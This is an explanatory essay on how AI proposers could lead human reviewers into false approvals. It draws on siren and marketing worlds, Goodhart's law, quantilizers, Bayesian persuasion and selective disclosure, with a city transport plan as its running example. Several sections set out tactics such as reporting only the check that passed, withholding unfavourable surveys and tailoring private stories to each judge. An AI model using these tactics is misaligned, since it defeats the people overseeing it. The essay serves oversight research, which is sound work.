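# Can people be manipulated into approving what an AI proposes? The evidence and what it means for human oversight

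## Approval after inspection and three ways to influence the judge

Many plans for keeping AI systems under human control rely on a person's approval. In these approval schemes, the system proposes an outcome, a plan or a piece of work, a person inspects it, and it goes ahead only if the person accepts it. Such a scheme protects people only as far as the reviewer's judgement is sound, and the proposal itself can influence that judgement.

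Suppose a city asks an AI system for a transport plan for the next twenty years. The system returns several hundred pages, with two tram lines, a tunnel, new parking charges, traffic forecasts for every district, a budget, and pictures of the finished streets. A committee of seven councillors studies the plan for two months, asks the system questions, reads a summary and votes.

The AI is the proposer. If software generated ten thousand variants of the plan and kept the one with the highest score, that search is also part of the proposer. The councillors are the judges. Their inspection criteria are everything they use to decide: their views about what a city needs, the questions they think of asking, the checks they run on the traffic model, the summary, and the impression the pictures leave on them. A false approval occurs when they accept a plan they would reject if fully informed. For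 example, the tunnel might run through ground that will double its cost, and nothing in the material leads anyone to ask about it.

That definition judges an approval by the judges' own standards. If the committee would have voted for the tram plan knowing all the facts, its approval was not false, even if a resident who dislikes trams calls the plan a mistake. A bad outcome doesn't prove that an approval was false either, because a plan can fail for reasons nobody could have known at the time of the vote.

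A small example comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the city manager, Lee Spell, gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres in December 2025 and asked for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3–0, and one member praised the work without knowing who had done it. The council missed faults in the text. According to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, it named a heavy-industrial zoning district that the city's code lacks. It also gave the city manager a power over cooling systems that Kingsland normally leaves to its planning commission or council. It is unclear whether this was a false approval. The council rescinded the ordinance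 in May, but that was after it emerged that there had been no public hearing, so we don't know how the members would have voted had they known about the faults in the text.

### Where the pattern occurs

The purest approval scheme exists only in theory. A question-answering AI with no means of acting by itself describes possible futures, together with the steps that would bring them about, and people pick one. (Stuart Armstrong's "siren world", a future that passes inspection while hiding something terrible, is an objection to exactly this scheme.)

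People also approve AI output during training, through small judgments made on a very large scale. Developers of chat models pay people to score or compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what scored well. If a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, that false approval trains the model to give more answers like the wrong one.

Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, may have to approve or reject single actions. Claude Code, a programming agent, originally required the user's permission by default before it ran a command or modified a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports the company's own count that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, and uses it to justify a default with fewer interruptions.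 The figure does not show how many approvals were false, because most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. Even a user who reads every prompt can make mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, opening a customer file and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that does one after the other may have leaked the file.

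Governments have begun to apply the pattern to their own rules. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its general counsel wants a complete draft ready for the government's regulatory reviewers within 30 days of the first idea. West Tamar Council in Tasmania gave AI a smaller part in its ten-year plan. According to the *West Tamar Community Strategic Plan* (2026), the software scanned, compared and summarised government documents, while the council handled interpretation, judgement and final drafting. An AI in that role doesn't propose a plan, but its summaries still affect which facts reach the people who decide, so they form part of the inspection criteria.

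Approval is a narrow form of human oversight, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce risk, in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so signing off on a plan is not effective oversight unless it does that. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

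### Perception, conversation and long argument

A proposer can influence the judge through perception. The transport plan's pictures, colours and page layout can change what the councillors notice or feel drawn to, without giving them any claim to check. The extreme case comes from image recognition, where researchers compute small changes to a picture, called adversarial perturbations, that alter how a program classifies it. How far anything similar works on people is an empirical question.

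Conversation differs because the AI can respond to what the judge says. If a councillor objects to the parking charges, the system can answer with facts, comparisons or flattery. Randomised trials published in 2026 measured this kind of influence directly. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), an urban planning study, participants discussed a real street project in Lausanne with two chatbots. The researchers had written the chatbots' instructions from the city's planning documents. The prepared answers acknowledged a concern and then argued for the project, in places attributing objections to habit or opposition rather than evidence. Some participants thought the chatbots favoured the project.

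A long argument can go further and change the judge's criteria. Over several weeks, the AI might persuade the committee that minutes saved matter more than seats provided, then that the city-wide average matters more than the worst-served district, and then that the bus routes to the outer suburbs fail by these criteria. Each step looks reasonable at the time, and the committee ends up voting to close the routes by standards it did not hold at the start. Careful judging protects less against this than one would hope, because a judge has to follow the argument closely to be moved by it. Evidence about one way of influencing a judge also transfers poorly to the others. For example, we can't estimate the effect of a month of argument from a laboratory finding about images shown for a fraction of a second.

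Persuasion is changing someone's belief, attitude or choice by communication, whether truthful or not. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts any influence on belief or behaviour as persuasion, so it classes manipulation as a subset. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Under the narrower definition given here, which requires communication, a picture that sways a councillor through colour alone is manipulation but not persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulation is often covert, and that its most dangerous forms work on people who do not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting.

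The line is hard to draw in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to draw it. When one of the Lausanne chatbots puts an objection down to habit, for example, it may be making a fair remark about how people react to change, or it may be avoiding the objection. The line matters less for false approval, though, because a proposer that makes only true statements can still leave out the soil survey, and the committee will then be as wrong about the tunnel as if it had heard a lie.

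### A proposer that misleads and a process that selects

False approvals can happen without anyone intending them. Transport researchers have argued over this for years. Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, held that the regular cost overruns of roads and railways must reflect misrepresentation by their promoters, because honest errors would scatter around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that this does not follow. They took 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random, unbiased errors to these figures and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs.

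When the random errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the chosen projects cost about 15 per cent more than forecast on average, and the forecasts overstated benefits by about as much. At 50 per cent, the gap grew to around 30 per cent. No one in the simulation lied, but projects were more likely to reach the top hundred if their errors made them look better than they were. A disappointing project therefore does not prove that its promoter was dishonest, though Eliasson and Fosgerau do not deny that promoters sometimes deceive. In their simulation, picking by forecast still beat picking at random by a wide margin.

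An AI proposer can select among proposals much more intensively than a transport ministry with a list of 461 projects. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a planning system in which simulated residents repeatedly evaluate a proposal and a planning program revises it in response. The revisions favour whatever raises the evaluation, which might be a better bus service or only a more agreeable description of the same one. This can happen without any part of the system aiming to deceive, so even a reliable guarantee that an AI does not aim to deceive would remove only part of the danger.

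### Five questions about any study of influence

Whether a finding about influence bears on an approval scheme depends on the answers to five questions.

1. How large is the effect? A technique that moves one councillor in fifty and a technique that moves one in three call for different precautions.
2. How precisely can the proposer aim it? Putting people in a slightly better mood towards everything is a long way from making a particular committee accept a particular tunnel.
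3. How long does it last? If the vote comes at the end of the meeting, an hour is enough. A plan that returns for a fresh decision every few years needs influence that endures or that the proposer can renew.
4. Does the person notice? Some of the Lausanne participants did, and a judge who notices can discount what he or she hears or ask for a second opinion.
5. Does it hold for motivated experts with time and tools? Many experiments test volunteers with little at stake and a few minutes to spend. Expertise alone is no guarantee, however. ChatGPT also wrote a water ordinance for Kingsland, and the city's water superintendent read it before it went to the council. When reporters later asked him about the fees, he did not recognise a $50 inspection charge, and he said that a $25 annual fee should have been a one-time payment, Tom's Hardware reports.

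### How to read an effect size

Experiments often report influence in percentage points. Imagine that researchers recruit 2,000 residents and assign them at random: half read a neutral description of the transport plan, and half discuss it with a chatbot that argues in its favour. Afterwards 40 per cent of the readers approve of the plan, against 46 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot. The effect is 6 percentage points. (Approval is also 15 per cent higher in relative terms, which sounds more impressive and describes the same result.)

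The readers are the control group. Without them, the researchers could not separate the chatbot's influence from anything else that changes people's answers, such as learning about the plan at all or a news story that week. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 100 in each, it would be about 14, which is too large to distinguish the effect from chance.

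Other experiments measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare the group averages. An average shift of 5 points may mean that everyone moved by 5, which changes the votes only of people who were already near the line between approving and rejecting. It may also mean that one person in ten moved by 50, which could change the votes of firm opponents.

A small average effect can matter a great deal when there are many decisions. If a judge lets through 5 per cent of harmful proposals and influence raises this to 7 per cent, the chance that at least one of twenty harmful proposals gets through rises from 64 to 77 per cent, assuming each is judged independently. A small effect can also matter when decisions are rarely reversed. Swedish transport projects must pass three government decisions before construction starts, and in principle any of these can stop a project. Eliasson (2024),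 in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that projects very rarely drop out once they have entered the national plan, even though estimated costs rose by 28 per cent on average between the early and the late planning stage. The first approval is therefore in effect the final one, although it rests on the weakest information, and a slight influence at that stage may be enough to get a bad project through.

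Conversely, a large effect does limited damage when people can reverse the decision. Software practitioners seem to know this. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they cared about whether they could undo an agent's action as well as whether to allow it. But somebody has to spot the mistake in time. In Kingsland, Emily Floore, the director of a local group, St. Marys Riverkeeper, raised the missing hearing in April, and the council rescinded the ordinance 4–0 on 11 May. By then a businessman had applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that would allow data centres, though he withdrew the application a week before the council acted.

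Using several judges can also reduce the impact of a large effect, depending on the voting rule. If a persuasive AI raises each councillor's chance of a false approval from 10 to 40 per cent, and three councillors must all agree, the chance that all three err is 6.4 per cent. Under a simple majority of the three, the chance of a false approval is about 35 per cent, only slightly lower than with a single judge. Both figures depend on the councillors erring independently, which is optimistic when all three have read the same summary, looked at the same pictures and questioned the same AI.

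## Theory: what happens when the best-looking option is chosen

In the simulation of Swedish road and rail projects, choosing projects by their forecasts still worked better than choosing at random. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that a far more thorough search could leave people with a terrible option that they had inspected carefully and accepted freely.

### From an evil designer to a plain search

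Armstrong's argument starts with an AI that is much more intelligent than any human and secretly evil. Its builders have taken strong precautions, so it can only answer questions and must answer them honestly. They ask it to design possible futures for humanity, along with the steps that would bring each one about. They inspect the designs, and if they approve one, its steps unfold exactly as described. The AI therefore controls only which designs it presents.

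The builders' inspection criteria cover only a small part of a world with billions of people in it. The AI can therefore design a future that does well on everything the builders will examine, and put as much suffering as it can where they won't look. Such a future is called a siren world. Armstrong imagined that it might at first seem complicated and frightening rather than attractive, with a hint of something worth exploring. It might then resolve every doubt so well that the inspectors felt they were learning what a good life is.

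Next he removes the evil AI, whose only role was to show that siren worlds exist among the possible futures. If it could design such a world, a program that searched all possible futures for the one people would rate highest would come across that world too.

Armstrong thinks adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the builders screen futures with a summary score, then run automated tests, then look at the remaining futures themselves. The search now favours futures that score well on the summary, pass the tests and appeal to the inspectors. The inspection criteria already include every method the judges use, so there is no independent check left to catch what those methods miss.

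A marketing world, unlike a siren world, contains no planned evil. It ranks first because everything in it serves only to look good on inspection, so it may still be a terrible place to live. Armstrong illustrates this with two superintelligent rulers who compete for the highest score on a scale they both know. One has a population of independent, happy people. The other has puppets that can display any feeling so convincingly that no observer can tell it is fake. The puppets will score higher, since people who are really happy don't constantly demonstrate it to a hypothetical observer.

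A siren transport plan would run the tunnel through bad ground because its designer wants the tunnel to fail and knows that no councillor will ask about the soil. A marketing plan would put the trams on the streets that appear in the pictures, and service elsewhere would be poor only because it never affected the score.

### How the size of the search changes the risk

Suppose one option in 1,000 is acceptable, one in 1,000,000 is deceptive, and the rest are visibly bad. A program draws options at random, ranks them by how good they look to the judge, and returns the top one. Any deceptive option outranks every acceptable one. If the program draws N options, the chance that at least one is deceptive is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N.

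| Options searched | Chance of at least one acceptable option | Chance of at least one deceptive option | Chance that the winner is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 7,000 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A search through 1,000 options often finds no acceptable one. The best search size is about 7,000 options, and searching more than that adds risk with almost no benefit. A pool of a million options contains about 1,000 acceptable options and, on average, one deceptive option, yet the judge chooses a deceptive option 63 per cent of the time.

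Nobody can calculate the best search size for a real decision, because nobody knows how common acceptable worlds are, or how common siren and marketing worlds are. A wider gap between these rates leaves more room for error. In one of Armstrong's illustrations, acceptable worlds are 10^20 times as common as siren and marketing worlds, so a search could be a hundred times larger than necessary and still run almost no risk.

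The judge can avoid the trade-off by looking at options one by one and taking the first that passes. The chance that this option is deceptive is 1 in 1,001, because acceptable options outnumber deceptive ones by 1,000 to 1. That chance is the same whether the full list holds ten thousand options or ten billion, and the judge has to look at about 1,000 on average to find one that passes. Picking at random among all the options that pass carries the same risk but takes more work.

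These rules are safe only if nobody builds deceptive options on purpose. If a proposer adds deceptive options until they are as common as acceptable ones, the first option to pass is deceptive half the time. If the proposer also decides the order, it can put a deceptive one first. One reader of Armstrong's argument pointed out that deceptive options might be common even without malice. A future run by an AI with slightly wrong values could look much like a good one, and it is probably easier to get an AI's values slightly wrong than exactly right. If most of the options that pass are bad, stopping early helps little.

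### When merit comes in degrees

Real options are rarely just good, bad or deceptive. A more general model gives each option a true value V and a score S = V + E, where E is the judge's error. Zero is the average option, and the unit is the standard deviation of V, which measures how widely true values vary.

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the winner's score then reflects its true value. The best-looking of 1,000 options has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3. With a million options, the score rises to 6.9 and the true value to 3.4. (A judge who made no errors would choose options with expected true values of 3.2 and 4.9.) A wider search therefore increases the gap between score and true value, but it still finds a better option on average. Even if errors spread three times as widely as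 true values, so that only a tenth of the winner's score reflects its true value, a wider search still helps a little.

This result depends on how rare enormous errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, enormous ones are so rare that a search of realistic size won't find many. But a judge might be roughly right about almost every plan and very wrong about a few, for example because a fault in the traffic model predicts more passengers on some tram lines than the city has residents. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

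For example, let true values follow a bell curve as before, and let the chance of an error above x be 1/x³ for every x above 1. The chance of an error above 10 is then 1 in 1,000, while the chance of a true value above 10 is less than 1 in 10^23, so an option that scores far above 10 almost certainly does so because of error. Suppose the judge sets a pass mark and picks at random among the options above it. The chosen option's true value averages about 1.1 with a pass mark of 4 and about 0.3 with a pass mark of 10. With a pass mark of 100, the average is about 0.03, which is hardly better than that of an option picked at random from all the options.

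Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the pass mark eventually brings the average true value of the passing options back down to the average of all options. If extreme errors become rare fast enough and true value has no upper limit, raising the pass mark instead increases the average true value of the passing options without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats a score as true value plus error, and finds a worse result for errors whose probability falls as a power of their size. If these errors have a heavier tail than true value does, higher scores among the top options go with lower true value.

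Light tails don't guarantee a good choice when error and true value are related, which is likely in practice. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge who makes no errors about very good or very bad options but large ones about middling options, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every true value. An option with a score of 10 is almost certainly a middling one with a huge error, because true values of 10 hardly ever occur. However high a score the judge requires, the average true value of the approved options can't get far above 1.

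It is unclear which of these models fits human judges. As a substitute for human judges, Kwa and colleagues studied one small and one medium-sized reward model. Reward models are programs that learn from human ratings to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answer. Most of the scores they collected looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. They took this as evidence, but not proof, that the errors were light-tailed too, and they could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Other researchers had found that a chatbot's answers got worse when it was trained too hard to score well on a reward model. Independent light-tailed errors would not cause that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are linked.

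### Goodhart's law and its variants

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In an approval scheme, the inspection criteria are the measure, and selecting a proposer for its ability to win approval makes them a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

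The bell-curve case is called regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, and only a perfect measure prevents this. It is also the easiest variant to deal with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and recommends correcting for it with ordinary probability theory. In the equal-variance example, a judge who knows the variances can halve the winning score to get a fair estimate of the winning option's value.

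Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes options into a range where the old relation between measure and value no longer holds. The relation may have been an approximation that worked only for ordinary cases. For example, a city might conclude from small road widenings that more lanes mean shorter journeys, then approve a motorway through the centre. The measuring device may also fail at the extremes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for. Marketing worlds are a case of extremal Goodhart because people formed their idea of what a good life looks like in a world that nobody had arranged for their inspection. A typical option is less likely to be misjudged, since it resembles the cases on which people learned to judge.

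In causal Goodhart, someone changes a sign of quality without changing the quality. Competent planning offices tend to write clear summaries, so a clear summary is some evidence of a good plan. If an AI rewrites the summary of a bad plan, the plan stays bad, and clarity becomes weaker evidence for every plan that follows. Unlike in the extremal case, the rewritten summary need not be extreme or unusual.

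In adversarial Goodhart, of which siren worlds are the extreme form, another agent knows the measure and has its own goals. Suppose a contractor notices that councillors overrate plans with attractive pictures, and commissions such pictures only for the plans that would earn it the most. Pictures and profit are unrelated across all possible plans, but they go together among the plans the councillors select. The councillors are then unknowingly selecting for the contractor's profit, and the more selective they are, the more the contractor earns.

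*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that its regressional category does not seem to be what the original law was about. The distinction between accidental and deliberate failure still matters for interpreting the evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how quality fell under heavy optimisation, but its models were too weak to manipulate their scores on purpose, and the paper warned that the measured curves might not hold for models that could.

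### Searching less

Armstrong's remedy was to weaken the search, for example by satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. He would define a future as acceptable if people inspecting it would call it really great, then pick at random from the acceptable futures. Siren and marketing worlds would be a small minority of these. But Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies to this rule of picking at random above a pass mark. When errors are heavy-tailed, a satisficer who demands an extraordinary score does no better than someone who picks blindly.

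Another way is to limit which options the search can reach. Armstrong imagines people facing 25 yes-or-no decisions that will shape the future, such as which investments to make or which charities to support. These give 2^25, or about 33.5 million, possible futures. At the rates in the table, a pool of that size would contain about 34 deceptive options, so the protection must also depend on how the options arise. Nobody tailored these futures to pass an inspection, so deceptive ones should be much rarer among them than in the table. Armstrong says it is crucial that none of the 25 decisions switch on an AI that itself optimises for passing the inspection.

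Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that puts a mathematical limit on the harm. The rule needs a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a human planner would be to propose it. A system that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the planners, and as q approaches zero it becomes a search for the highest score.

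The limit follows in two steps. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to one. Scaling up a fraction q to a whole multiplies each probability by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, where harm can be zero but never negative. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so

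Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

If a quantilizer draws from the top fraction q of the base distribution, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the planners it imitates, and one that draws from the top 1 per cent causes at most 100 times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The bound holds however closely a harmful action resembles a good one, because the proof uses only how often the action occurs in the base distribution.

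In the earlier example, an option drawn from the top thousandth is acceptable 99.9 per cent of the time and deceptive 0.1 per cent of the time, the highest rate of deception the bound allows. Drawing from the top hundred-thousandth raises that rate to 10 per cent with no benefit, since every option in the top thousandth already looks acceptable.

If the judge knows only the average hidden harm in the base distribution, no rule offers a better guarantee than quantilization. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that this guarantee depends on the kind of error in the score. It holds when there is a limit to how far the score can understate an option's true value. If the score can understate value by any amount but overstate it only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the better guarantee. If errors can be arbitrarily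 large in both directions, a quantilizer has no guarantee.

Carey also tested the idea on three simple computer games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In one, a program was supposed to make a hopping figure travel forward, but its score measured only how far the figure leaned forward. A program trained to maximise this score made the figure lean over and fall. Quantilizers did better than the maximising program in all three games, but they did not always beat plain imitation of the human players. A quantilizer drawing from the top 1 per cent did much better than imitation in the hopping game, while quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

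Taylor's rule has weaknesses in practice, some of which she identified herself. It gives weaker protection when decisions repeat. Suppose a disaster needs two separate actions, each of which a human would take once in 1,000 cases, independently. People would cause the disaster once in a million pairs of decisions. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent for each decision can take each action once in 100 cases and cause the disaster once in 10,000 pairs, which is 100 times as often. This problem is much more likely to arise with an AI agent that makes hundreds of small decisions than with a city that adopts one plan.

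The base distribution also has to be safe. If a hostile AI generates the options, deceptive ones may be common from the start, and limiting the increase in their rate to even a modest factor gives no protection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the method gains little for the computation it uses, compared with using a larger model. Drawing from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples and gives only as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices. A reply there accepts part of this but defends quantilizers for cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

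### Objections to the argument

Readers challenged several steps of Armstrong's argument. He had anticipated one objection, that good futures may greatly outnumber siren worlds because a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it, while a good future only has to be good. In the table, acceptable options outnumber deceptive ones by 1,000 to 1 at every search size, but a large search still ends in deception because the deceptive option scores highest.

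The danger depends mostly on that assumption. If deceptive options scored only as well as acceptable ones, a search through a million would return a deceptive one about 0.1 per cent of the time, the same as a search through ten thousand. For a larger search to be more dangerous, the judge's enthusiasm must be able to rise beyond what a really good option would produce. The danger can remain even with a yes-or-no vote, where every plan that passes counts the same, because something still has to decide which plan reaches the committee. If software picks the one it expects the councillors to like most, it is still ranking plans by expected enthusiasm.

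A second critic accepted that a top-scoring option could be bad, but asked why it should be worse than a random option among those that pass. If the scores of acceptable options carry no further information about their true value, the top scorer is on average as good as a random pick, and raising the bar neither helps nor hurts. Armstrong answered that even one siren or marketing world in the pool would be enough, whatever the share of bad options, because that one would win. His answer is correct under his assumption about scores, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. The critic also pointed out that restricting a search to realistic futures brings in information about what people want, since people's aims help determine which futures are realistic. Some of the benefit of a constrained search may come from that information, and a small search without it would be less safe.

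A further objection is that Armstrong's case against marketing worlds assumes a trade-off, in which looking good uses up resources that being good would need. This is plausible when resources are fixed. If a city has €100 million for a district and the councillors inspect the streets but not the drains, the highest-scoring plan spends everything on the streets. But many good things occur together. A plan chosen for low traffic deaths will probably also reduce serious injuries, even if nobody asks about them. Whether hard selection leads to worse outcomes therefore depends on how the things people inspect relate to the things they don't, which can differ between decisions.

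Others doubted that the search could ever happen, since no computer can work through all possible futures. Paul Christiano, whose idea of an idealised decision process had inspired the siren world, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. He had wanted exhaustive search only for finding formal descriptions of physics and human brains, not for picking good worlds. Keeping the search no more powerful than the evaluation is a sensible rule for designers, but current approval schemes often break it. For example, software can produce ten thousand versions of a transport plan for a committee that needs two months to read one.

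## Theory: how a careful reasoner can still be led to a wrong approval

In the models of search and selection, wrong approvals came from errors in the judge's scores. But even a judge who makes no errors of reasoning can be misled, because the proposer often decides what evidence she sees.

### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a hypothetical prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30 per cent of such defendants are guilty. She considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report the full results honestly.

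Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a cruder test that is positive for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones test positive, and the other 40 innocent ones test negative. After a positive result, the probability of guilt is 30/60, just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

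Half of these convictions are false approvals. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right in 70 cases with the test (30 convictions and 40 acquittals) and would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor loses nothing when a test comes out negative, because the judge would have acquitted that person anyway.

A ground survey with a few widely spaced boreholes could work the same way for the city's tunnel. It would clear every sound route, but also many unsound ones. The councillors might know this and still find the result just good enough to approve the route.

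Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's belief, averaged over all possible results, equal the belief she started with. Here, that average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. So if she starts at p and convicts at a higher threshold t, he can get a conviction in at most p/t of cases. With a threshold of 90 per cent, that is one case in three. His best test would still convict all 30 guilty defendants, but only about 3 of the 70 innocent ones. The stricter standard doesn't lead the judge to acquit any guilty defendants here, because the prosecutor can run a more accurate test. If he couldn't, it would make her acquit guilty people, just as a strict committee may turn down good plans.

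In the model, the prosecutor commits to a test before he sees any result, the judge knows how the test works, and the prosecutor can't hide or distort what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these assumptions are a fair approximation in some settings, such as drug trials, whose designs researchers must register before they enrol patients. They also prove that the prosecutor would do equally well if he could withhold results, provided he can't fake them and the judge knows which test he ran. No other way of communicating would get him more convictions, so a judge who reasons perfectly would convict at most 60 per cent of defendants.

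The prosecutor also has to know the judge's initial belief that the defendant is guilty. If that belief were 25 per cent, the same test would raise it to at most 44 per cent, and the judge would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's initial belief.

The doubtful assumption for an approval scheme is that the judge knows which tests the proposer ran. Suppose a cost check wrongly clears a bad plan 5 per cent of the time. If the AI runs twenty such checks independently on a bad plan, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will clear it. The AI can then report only that check, and a committee that believes it was the only one run will treat the result as strong evidence.

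### What silence tells the judge

A sceptical judge can learn a lot from a proposer who may withhold information but may not lie. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this situation in 1981. In the tunnel example, suppose the AI has surveyed the ground and scored it from 1 (very bad) to 10, with all scores equally likely. It can prove the score or keep quiet, and it wants the councillors to think as well of the ground as possible. The councillors know all this, but not the score.

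If the councillors took silence to mean average ground, a score of 5.5, an AI with a score of 6 or more would do better to publish it. Silence would then come only from scores of 1 to 5, which average 3, so an AI with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. That leaves scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so an AI with a 3 would also publish. This continues until only a score of 1 goes unpublished, so the councillors can read silence as a 1 and learn the score in every case, even though nobody forced the AI to disclose it.

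This reasoning breaks down if the councillors can't tell what the AI knows. Suppose they think there is an even chance that it never surveyed the ground. Its silence may then mean only that it has nothing to report, so they can't assume the worst. If they work through the same steps, they find that an AI with a score of 1 to 4 keeps quiet, and that their best estimate of the score when the AI is silent is about 4.6. They therefore give the worst ground in the city the same estimate as ground that nobody has examined.

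An AI can exploit this by not having the ground surveyed when a survey is likely to bring bad news and the committee won't hold its absence against the plan. The councillors also learn nothing from silence if it doesn't occur to them that the ground matters. If they do think of it but stop at the first step of the inference, taking silence to mean average ground, they will overrate every plan that comes without a survey.

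### New explanations for known facts

A judge who has all the facts can still be persuaded, because she has to decide what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who add no data and only propose ways to interpret it. People in its model find an interpretation more convincing if it makes the known facts more likely, given what they believed beforehand.

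Suppose the city already has one tram line. Over five years its passenger numbers rose, fell, fell, rose and rose. A councillor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that trams suit the city. In truth the yearly numbers go up or down at random, whether or not trams suit the city, so the councillor's belief should stay at 30 per cent. Under this explanation, the record has a probability of only 1 in 32, about 3 per cent.

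The AI truthfully points out that there were roadworks in both bad years, and it hides nothing. It argues that if trams suit the city, the line loses passengers only when there are roadworks, so the record was certain to turn out as it did. If trams don't suit the city, the record had a 10 per cent chance. Under this story, the probability of the record is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10% = 37%, so the story explains the facts far better than the truth does. A councillor who accepts it should now believe that trams suit the city with a probability of 0.3/0.37, or 81 per cent.

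The better a story fits the facts, the less it can raise someone's belief. If a person's initial belief is p and the story gives the facts an overall probability F, the new belief can't exceed p/F. A story that makes the facts certain (F = 1) can't raise any belief. But when the true explanation fits poorly, as "it was mostly chance" does, a persuader can easily offer a better fit and still have plenty of room to raise the belief. To make the councillor completely sure, the AI would need a story with a fit of at most 30 per cent, and a fit of 30 per cent is still about ten times better than the truth's. Schwartzstein and Sunderam write that people who know the true model can be misled most when that model fits poorly.

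Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably help. An opponent of the trams could reply that the record would have been the same in any case. That explanation fits the record perfectly and takes the councillor back to 30 per cent, which happens to be the right answer here. But if the record had contained real information, the same reply would have led the councillor to ignore it, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition does tend to neutralise the data. They also find that a persuader facing several people is more effective with private messages tailored to each of them. A single story has to work for the whole committee, but an AI that talks to the councillors separately can tell each a different one.

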